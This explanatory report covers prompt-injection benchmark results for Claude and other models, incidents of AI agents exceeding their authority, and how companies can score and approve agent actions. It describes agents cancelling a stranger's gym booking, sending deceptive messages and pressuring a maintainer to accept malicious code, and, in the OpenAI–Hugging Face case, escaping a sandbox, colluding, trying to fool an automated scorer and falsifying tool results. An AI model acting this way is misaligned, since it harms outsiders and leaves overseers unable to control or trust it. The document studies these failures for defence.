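Every model failed at least some of the time. Dziemian and colleagues' final figures cover 37 scenarios and exclude a trial round of four. Participants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. The smaller Claude models did slightly worse than Opus, with attack success rates of 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5.

Across all the models, those that scored higher on a difficult science test were not significantly more resistant to attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2. A developer's training methods seem to affect resistance more than the model's capability does.

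Success rates depend on the denominator. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts, including the many that participants abandoned without submitting, which gives 3.2%. Dividing by the 67,634 attacks submitted for judging would give 12.8%. A company that hires professional testers and counts only their finished attacks should compare its result with the 12.8% figure.

Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks developed on a weak model may therefore fail against a strong one, while attacks that beat a strong model often work on other models too. One participant's 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine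 models.

### Later rounds

All 13 models are now old. Gray Swan still holds competitions, and it collects the attacks that transfer well between models into a benchmark for newer ones. Anthropic reports the results in its system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. The July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 used 1,130 attacks in 28 new scenarios, and the September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 used 1,804 attacks in 37. The table gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds within the stated number of tries.

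| Model | July, 1 try | July, 15 tries | September, 1 try | September, 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | – | – |

The September comparison also included models from other developers. The most resistant of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 tries, and most were between 24% and 53%.

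Opus 5's 15-try rate more than doubled in under six weeks, most likely because the test gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. For the September test, Anthropic also added classifiers that pass some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. This made little difference to Fable 5.1's results on the benchmark. One attack succeeded in 1,653 runs answered by Opus 4.8, and four succeeded in 5,471 runs answered by Fable 5.1 itself.

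Comparisons between developers are less reliable than comparisons between Claude models. The Claude models ran without their special filters for prompt injection, while the other models ran on public services that may have had their own filters. A model also does worse if participants targeted it while the attacks were being collected. In September, Anthropic therefore reported only models that participants had not targeted. This is fairer, but every September figure describes attacks written for some other model, so an attacker who worked directly on Opus 5 might well succeed more often.

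Anthropic announced Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model's system card has a separate section on prompt injection, so a company choosing Fable 5.2 should rely on the newer results.

### Fifteen tries at 0.2%

If an attack has probability *p* of working on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

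1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For Opus 5 in July, *p* was 0.2% and *k* was 15, so the formula gives 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%, but the measured figure was 2.0%. Rounding does not explain the gap, because even a rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

The tries are not independent because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose no attack ever works in 29 of a benchmark's 30 scenarios, and each try has a 6% chance of success in the other one. The average rate for one try is 6% ÷ 30, or 0.2%. Over 15 tries, the chance of at least one success in the weak scenario is 1 − 0.94¹⁵, or about 60%. The average over all 30 scenarios is then 2.0%, which matches the measured result. Other patterns would also match it, but successes do seem to cluster. In September, Fable 5.1's rate at 15 tries was 4.1% when it operated a computer by screen and mouse, 0.3% in coding and 0.0%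 in tool use.

Older results show the effect more clearly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for up to 100 tries on an earlier Gray Swan test, and VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer without safeguards.

| Model | One try | Number of tries | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
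| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

When attackers rerun fixed attacks, the formula's result is an upper limit on the average, because differences between scenarios can only lower that average. An attacker who learns from each failure, like those in Nasr and colleagues' tests, can exceed this limit.

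An average over 37 scenarios may not describe the one system a company runs. In the 30-scenario example, a company whose assistant resembled the weak scenario would face a 60% chance of a break-in after 15 emails, while the other companies would face none, so the published 2.0% would be wrong for all of them. The same problem arises when many companies use the same agent. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes. If the email works on one company's agent, it will probably work on many of the others.

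### Zero successes in 129 scenarios

No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in July's 129-scenario browser test with safeguards on, but a run of zeros is compatible with a true rate above zero. If each of 129 independent trials has probability *p* of success, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹²⁹. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

At 95% confidence, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%, or about one attack in 43. When no attack succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this upper limit. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent trials without a success.

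The browser test does not meet the conditions for this calculation. Anthropic selected the 129 scenarios and made sure the model always encountered the attack, so the scenarios are not a random sample of what users' agents encounter. Anthropic also made ten attempts in each scenario. Counting all 1,290 attempts would lower the upper limit to 0.23%, but attempts in the same scenario are too similar to count as independent trials.

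The origin of the attacks is a bigger problem. Anthropic says testers first developed the attacks in the September version of the test, which had 110 scenarios, against Claude Opus 4.7. A criminal would develop attacks against whichever model the victim uses. The 2.3% limit therefore applies, at best, to further attacks like those in the test set, and no statistical method can extend it to attacks designed for Opus 5.

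Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 resisted every attack in the September test when the safeguards were on. One attack in 1,100 succeeded against Fable 5, after the system had passed the request to Opus 4.8.

### Results by setting, with safeguards on and off

The September card reports results in several settings, with and without prompt injection probes, which check what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser test's safeguards also include a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. For coding and computer use, the attacker was Shade, an automated program from Gray Swan that had 200 tries per scenario. The browser test used attacks by professional testers and allowed ten tries. Each cell gives the share of tries that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success.

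| Test | Opus 5, safeguards off | Opus 5, safeguards on | Fable 5.1, safeguards off | Fable 5.1, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older Shade | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 0.39% (11 of 40) | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Computer use | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
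| Browser | 2.09% (7 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

The choice of attacker matters more than anything else in the table. On the same 40 coding scenarios, Opus 5's rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93% when Gray Swan used a version of Shade trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Gray Swan trained both versions on the scenarios used in the test, an advantage real attackers rarely have, so Anthropic treats the higher figures as a stress test, not a forecast. They are still a good reason not to treat a low rate as a fixed property of a model.

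The settings are hard to compare because each used different scenarios and some used different attackers. Their ranking also changes from test to test. Tool use had the highest rate in the Arena, at 4.82%, ahead of computer use at 3.13% and coding at 2.51%, but it had the lowest rate for Fable 5.1. VentureBeat noted that Opus 4.8's figures differed about tenfold between settings. The invoice assistant works through tool calls, so the company should look for tool-use results and give less weight to a good browser score.

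Safeguards usually help, but by very different amounts. Against the stronger version of Shade, the probes cut the share of successful tries by 80% for Opus 5. For Claude Sonnet 5, which resisted best without probes, they cut it by only 19%, from 19.47% to 15.76%. Most of the attacks that got past Sonnet 5 apparently also got past the probes. Multiplying the failure rates of separate layers as though they were independent can therefore understate the risk. Applying the 80% reduction to Sonnet 5, for example, would have predicted a rate of about 4%.

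The word "safeguards" can also refer to different software at different times. When Anthropic earlier tested Opus 4.5 in a browser, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

### When one safeguard weakens another

Fable 5.1's coding results mostly measure a different model, Opus 4.8. To prevent people from using Fable 5.1 for hacking, its developer uses a classifier that passes requests that look like cyberattack work to Opus 4.8, which is less capable. Many of the coding injection tests triggered this classifier. In the test with the older version of Shade, Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses, and attacks succeeded in 9.77% of those. Fable 5.1 produced the other 369 responses, and no attack succeeded in any of them.

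That zero should be read as cautiously as the browser result. If the 369 requests were independent trials, the true rate could still be about 0.8%. They were also not a random sample, because they included only requests the classifier had considered harmless. In the test with the stronger Shade, Fable 5.1 also gave 2,826 direct responses without a successful attack. This is better evidence, but it has the same selection problem.

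The classifier probably reduces the risk of misuse while increasing the risk of prompt injection. Opus 5 seems to be affected too. Against the older version of Shade, its rate was 0.56% in July, when the test did not include the classifier, and 2.68% in September, when Opus 4.8 handled 57% of the requests. A test of the model alone would not have revealed this. Customers get the model and the classifier together, so the September figures are more relevant to them, even though they make the newer model look worse.

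### Ageing tests and uneven effort

Tests with fixed attacks become less useful as models improve. Anthropic stopped reporting an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. In June, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection test, and Opus 5 beat that result in July. Tests become less useful even faster when developers are given the attacks. Gray Swan gave each participating developer the Arena attacks on its own models, which helps the developer fix those models, but a good score on the same attacks afterwards is weak evidence that a model resists new ones.

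Human effort is also uneven. A few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the Arena's successful attacks, and participants chose which models and scenarios to attack. The organisers hid the models' names and varied their order between participants, so reputation should not have influenced the choice. Most models faced between 130 and 160 participants, and those with more attackers did not clearly have higher attack success rates. The ranking of models is therefore more reliable than the individual percentages.

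Gray Swan discovered that some runs labelled "without thinking" had let the models reason before answering. The July card listed Opus 5's rate for computer use without thinking as 0.39%. The corrected figure in September was 3.57%, about nine times as high, although the September test also included the classifier that passes requests to older models.

### What developers publish

Developers decide which tests to run and which results to release. VentureBeat observed that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 broke down prompt injection results by setting, while other developers' system cards did not. Publishing this breakdown makes Anthropic's models easier to criticise than those of a company that publishes a single average or nothing.

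Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It proposed the Arena competition and advised on its design, and its models did best. Gray Swan ran the competition and scored the attacks, and researchers from OpenAI, Meta and two government institutes contributed to the paper, so there is little reason to doubt the result. The browser test deserves more caution because Anthropic built it and outsiders cannot rerun it.

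Outside testing is spreading to smaller developers. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists Gray Swan's Shade, Arena and public bug bounty for prompt injection among the pre-release tests of the company's first open-weight model. When developers share a tester, their results are easier to compare, but any kind of attack that Gray Swan overlooks could be missing from several developers' reports.

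Bug bounties, which pay people to attack the current model, avoid some of the problems with recycled attacks. Anthropic had reported bounty results in earlier system cards, but the bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when the model's card came out, so customers could start using the model before those results were available.

### What a failed attack proves

One successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but failed attacks are evidence only about the methods the testers tried. For example, the earlier evaluation, in which no attack succeeded, had not included the attack that Rehberger later used successfully against Opus 5 in Claude Code's automatic mode.

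Attack tests also leave out harm that needs no attacker. An assistant could resist every planted instruction and still pay the same bill twice after a timeout. Testers can check for some of these failures by introducing ordinary faults, such as a slow payment system or a duplicate invoice, and watching what the assistant does.

If two testers spend a week on the invoice assistant and fail to get a payment through, the company learns that these two people could not do it in a week with the model, filters and permissions then in place. The supplier may replace the model soon afterwards, so the company should keep the testers' attacks and rerun them after every such change. It should also bring in new testers from time to time, because the old attacks will not find new kinds of weakness.

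## Incidents in which agents exceeded their authority

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI agent had removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. The user, identified only as Andrew, had asked the agent to book gym classes for him, and no attacker was involved. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an agent platform, and used Anthropic's Claude as its model, according to the security organisation AusCERT (2026).

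Within minutes, the agent reported a way to book classes weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) recounts that Andrew, who was fourth on the waiting list for another class, then asked whether he could move to the top. The agent cancelled the first person's place on the list before telling Andrew, and described the cancellation as a test. It could not reverse the change. Cyber Daily quotes its explanation that the person would have to rejoin at the back of the list.

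Andrew had moved only from fourth to third. Reaching the top by the same method would have meant removing two more people.

The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the booking service checked whether customers could make a reservation or join a waiting list, but not whether they owned the bookings they cancelled. This was a failure of complete mediation. Andrew had no right to cancel a stranger's booking, so his agent had no right to do so either.

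Andrew's agent treated a question as permission to act, and his side also lacked a control requiring it to get confirmation before making an irreversible change. An enforcement point that let the agent cancel only Andrew's own bookings would have prevented the harm despite the fault in the gym's software.

Andrew found out because the agent told him. The published evidence is mostly the agent's messages, and the company behind the booking software declined to discuss specific security matters. Outsiders therefore cannot check the agent's account against the booking log or confirm that the company has fixed the fault. The agent promised in the chat to use a dry run next time, but this does not change its permissions.

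The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the parent agency of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, responded by repeating its advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That would not have helped much here, because booking a gym class looks low-risk. ASD also gave more useful advice, that a person should review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when they involve outside services or other users.

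### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what new models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. In July 2026 it asked agents to solve security challenges on simulated networks, for example by finding a protected piece of data. It isolated the agents from its own systems but gave them open internet access so they could download tools. It switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities.

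AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. Agents also sent harmful files and deceptive messages to real people. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI found no evidence that these incidents caused real-world harm.

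The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. Nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. AISI says such monitoring could have caught or blocked the behaviour sooner.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and they did not break out of their sandbox. The access was meant for downloading software, but it also let them open accounts and write to strangers, which AISI had not intended to authorize. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not previously been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

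Some tasks were also misconfigured, so the agents wrongly believed they could not solve them within the rules. Misconfiguration cannot fully explain the behavior, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

AISI used the saved transcripts to review all 122 runs, first with automated scans and then by hand. In August, AISI could not tell from them when an agent understood that it was affecting real people, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional scenario.

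AISI now requires a justification for giving a test internet access, and is adding narrower network controls and live monitoring. It is also checking that tasks can be solved as intended and searching past evaluations for similar behaviour. It worked with GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

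Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. The company did not know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit a specified weakness in software. Most of the agents involved used an internal research model trained to be persistent, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. As in AISI's test, the usual cyber safeguards were off. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without direct internet access.

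The agents shared an internal service for installing software, and many had the same credential for it. They used the service to exchange messages and eventually to reach the internet, where they found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. By OpenAI's account, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 production servers, obtain production credentials and some internal data, and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform.

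OpenAI let outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used the unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of those that joined recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part because it might help the group.

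### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's monitoring had detected parts of this activity well before the attack:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym but decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken administrator control of the shared service, and take it offline |
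| 7 July | Cyber tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were involved |

The sandbox and the incident response both failed. Twice, staff investigated an alert and found agents misusing the service, but the tests continued or soon restarted. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July.

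Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) describes how OpenAI finally connected its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that the agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them while responding to the break-in.

### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had already decided that their tasks were impossible, so they would not have expected a stolen answer to contain a legitimate solution. METR's explanation is more specific and is based on the agents' messages and written reasoning, though it covers a shorter period than OpenAI's investigation.

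The two reports also disagree about whether the agents altered their records. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but none affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out having missed subtler cases. Neither report resolves the conflict. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope.

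The reported dates and totals differ partly because they refer to different things. A timeline in Fortune (2026) puts the start of the attack at 9 July, while OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. Fortune also gives a total of 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Hugging Face. METR's count of more than 70,000 covers messages and files the agents sent each other.

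METR's records were unusually extensive but incomplete. It had about 1,300 transcripts and estimated that they contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. OpenAI had copied the board on 20 July, after agents gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out. Keeping the messages in write-once storage that the agents could not access would have removed this doubt.

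METR had to delegate much of the reading, because of the volume of material, to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents sometimes made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing.

Hugging Face also used AI to reconstruct events from its logs, which took hours instead of days. Its first attempt failed because commercial models' safety filters blocked requests containing real attack data. It switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and advises other companies to have one ready before an incident.

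### What the two companies changed

Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced credentials. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI shut down the research model and removed the shared software service from the test environment. Its August plan added separate layers of network isolation and wider monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This rule addresses what went wrong on 27 June more directly than better detection would.

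Based on its own reconstruction after the break-in, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day beforehand. It also reports, from the same reconstruction, that Codex's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI tested. The reviewer did far worse in Yang and colleagues' tests on ordinary software operations, so it may detect break-ins more easily than subtle misuse of access.

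In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described an offline environment for training and testing its most capable models. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. The models found ways past some of them, so OpenAI made further repairs before resuming training.

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November, describes a central system that tracks research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains that the software running the model checks a job's permission each time the job requests more output. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request, a fail-safe default. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which comes from caching earlier permission checks, a kind of shortcut that Saltzer and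 Schroeder distrusted.

The 35 seconds start when a person or an automated monitor decides to stop a job. In June and July, OpenAI lost days because staff did not make that decision, so a faster switch alone would not have helped. Stopping a model also does not undo its changes or delete what it has copied. On 19 July, agents using a different model found secret keys left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. Responders therefore have to revoke credentials and remove unauthorised accounts as well as stop the agents.

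OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* brought these measures together on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors all internal model use that involves tools, and says the July incident showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

### The failures by control

| Control | Gym booking | AISI test | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
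|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | Missing: the service did not check who owned a booking | Too broad: open internet access for downloading tools | Failed: agents got out through a shared service |
| Stated limits on behaviour | None reported | No instruction to leave outsiders alone | Agents ignored an instruction to use only the specified weakness |
| Approval of risky actions | Missing | Missing at AISI; an outside maintainer refused the code | Missing |
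| Monitoring | The agent reported its own action | General monitoring raised an alert on the fourth day | Alerts worked, but staff did not stop the tests for good |
| Reversal | The agent could not restore the booking | AISI and GitHub removed leftover material | Both companies rebuilt systems and revoked credentials |
| Main public evidence | The agent's messages | AISI's review of 122 runs | Both companies' logs and METR's review of transcripts |

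The flaw in the gym's system is the simplest to fix, because ordinary software can check who owns a booking regardless of how the agent behaves. AISI needed to grant narrower permissions. OpenAI had intended to grant narrow permissions, but its sandbox depended on a shared service that the agents could compromise. The gym and Hugging Face had no control over the agents' instructions, so they could rely only on limits in their own systems.

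In each case, at least some of the agents could not reach their goal by the permitted route, or believed they could not. Andrew had no proper way to jump a waiting list, and some of AISI's tasks appeared unsolvable. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests made up 22% of the benchmark's 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This fits the earlier finding that models choose more powerful tools after a failure. An organisation can reduce the pressure on agents to exceed their authority by checking that a task is possible and giving the agent an acceptable way to report that it is stuck.

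Outsiders also did much to limit the damage. A volunteer maintainer stopped the malicious code in AISI's test, and Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. AISI acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

### How common such failures are

These cases do not show how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use. Agents did so in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, about 8%, but they had open internet access and no cyber filters, and some of their tasks were faulty. The runs were also not independent, because some agents reused what others had left behind. The rates for Mythos 5 (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) are therefore poor estimates of how often either model would exceed its authority when handling invoices.

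METR's figures have a similar problem. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR mainly studied those that had used the message board. Its finding that 7% of transcripts contained falsified tool results therefore applies to that group, not to all the agents. METR's investigation also did not cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants fuller investigations to cover such causes but acknowledges that these could take weeks or months.

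Whether an incident becomes public depends on who looks for it and whether they are willing to disclose it. AI developers and government testers keep detailed transcripts, and some publish embarrassing results. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had seen model activity exceed the intended boundaries of their tests. A company whose invoice assistant pays the wrong supplier has less reason to announce it, and may blame a clerk or a software fault. An increase in published incidents could therefore reflect more failures, better detection or greater openness.

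Nobody has published how many tasks agents complete in ordinary use without exceeding their authority, so the rate of failures is unknown. The number of failures is uncertain too. The gym case became public because the agent reported what it had done and Andrew's story reached a journalist. If the agent had not reported it, the person it removed might have assumed that the booking system had made a mistake.

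## How organisations decide how much access to give

A company has to decide what its agents may do, even though it doesn't know how often they will fail. Each permission lets an agent do more useful work but raises the loss it could cause, and each check on that permission takes time.

Suppose the invoice assistant handles 100 invoices a day, and letting it prepare payments saves a clerk four minutes on each. At £30 an hour, the time saved is worth £200 a day. If a wrong payment costs the company £1,000 on average, the permission loses money when there is more than one wrong payment every five working days, or one in 500 invoices. A one-minute check of each payment by a person would cost £50 a day, so it would pay for itself if it stopped one wrong payment every twenty working days.

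The main weakness of this calculation is that the company can only guess the error rate. The £1,000 average also hides the rare payment that costs far more. The company knows much more about the actions themselves, such as whether it can undo them, so those facts are a better basis for permissions.

### Scoring an action

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is hard to estimate, but organisations can instead use exposure to untrusted content as a practical substitute, because outsiders can steer an action only if their text can influence it. This substitute misses cases where an agent oversteps without an attacker, as in the gym booking.

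A company could score each action from 0 to 2 on three scales:

| Score | Reversibility | Value at stake | Exposure to untrusted content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company can fully undo it | Trivial | Outside text has no influence |
| 1 | Undoing it costs time or money | Up to £2,000, or ordinary business data | Outside text can choose between options the company has approved |
| 2 | Nobody can undo it or its effects | More than £2,000, or a lasting change to records | Outside text can supply the target or the contents |

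Actions with a total of 0 to 2 go ahead automatically, a person approves those with 3 to 5, and the enforcement point refuses any that score 6. On a day when the invoice assistant requests 500 actions, the result might be:

| Action | Times a day | Reversibility | Value | Exposure | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an email to the invoice address | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Automatic |
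| Look up a supplier or order | 200 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Automatic |
| Prepare a payment for an open order, to an established supplier's account on record | 94 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Automatic |
| Send a template confirmation to the address on record | 66 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Automatic |
| Prepare a payment to a supplier added in the past 90 days | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | A person approves |
| Send a supplier a reply in free text | 12 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | A person approves |
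| Change bank details to those in an email | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Refused |

Preparing a payment scores 0 for reversibility because a person still has to release it. If the assistant could release payments itself, an ordinary payment would score 4 instead of 2 and would need approval.

The scores apply only within the grant. Preparing a £50,000 payment for an open order would score 3, but the assistant's £2,000 limit still rules it out. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying bans first, then the list of automatic approvals, and sending everything else to a person, so any action that nobody foresaw gets a human check.

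People will disagree about the scores. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), three simulated reviewers, each a language model playing a different character, labelled 125 actions by coding agents. The "pragmatic" reviewer labelled 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Human reviewers might differ more or less than that, but a company would do well to agree on its scores in advance instead of leaving them to whoever is on duty. The Australian guidance adds that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs approval.

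### Five hundred approvals a day

If a person had to approve all 500 actions and spent one minute on each, the work would take eight hours and twenty minutes. The scores above leave 18 actions for approval, so a reviewer could spend five minutes on each and finish in an hour and a half.

Sandboxing also reduces the number of approvals, because an agent needs permission only to go outside the sandbox. Anthropic introduced a sandbox for Claude Code in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) and found that it reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The same reduction would bring 500 approvals down to 80, which would take an hour and twenty minutes. The reduction would probably be smaller for an invoice assistant, because much of a coding agent's work stays inside one folder, while payments and emails are meant to affect other systems.

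### Why people approve almost everything

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high acceptance rate does not prove that users are careless, because a careful reviewer would also accept 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Measuring how careful users are requires testing them with requests they should refuse.

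Anthropic tested how often people refuse a dangerous command when a permission prompt asks them to approve it. The 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and did not know which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

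At a detection rate of 13.6%, the £50 daily check on payments would pay for itself only if the assistant prepared a wrong payment about every three working days. Human review also added little to the automated check, which missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. The testers caught 6 of those 116.

Anthropic ran this study to support a product decision. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so people guarding their employer's money may do better. The 89% figure also overstates how well the checker works, because the commands were obviously dangerous. In the March tests, the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. It usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Yang and colleagues found far more misses when requests did not state their limits. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes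 changes to live systems.

People are better at reviewing an agent's actions when a larger share of the actions they see are wrong. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. Some participants approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote standing rules that set each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, to "allow", "ask" or "never".

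The standing rules gave the weakest protection. People using them blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, 20 percentage points less than people who approved each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, 133 did so because the user approved them when asked. The scoring method has the same weakness if a company gives most actions a middle score to avoid an argument.

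### When more checking makes a system less safe

Turan modelled how fatigue changes the best number of approvals. In the model, a reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some capacity, *C*. The chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. For the review numbered *n*, the chance is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 50 reaches the minimum at the 90th review. If that reviewer had to approve all 500 of the invoice assistant's actions, the remaining 410 would get almost no scrutiny.

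Turan then used the 125 labelled actions to simulate a checker that either allowed an action or sent it to the reviewer. The table compares sending the optimal share of actions to the reviewer with sending all of them.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when sending everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
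| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

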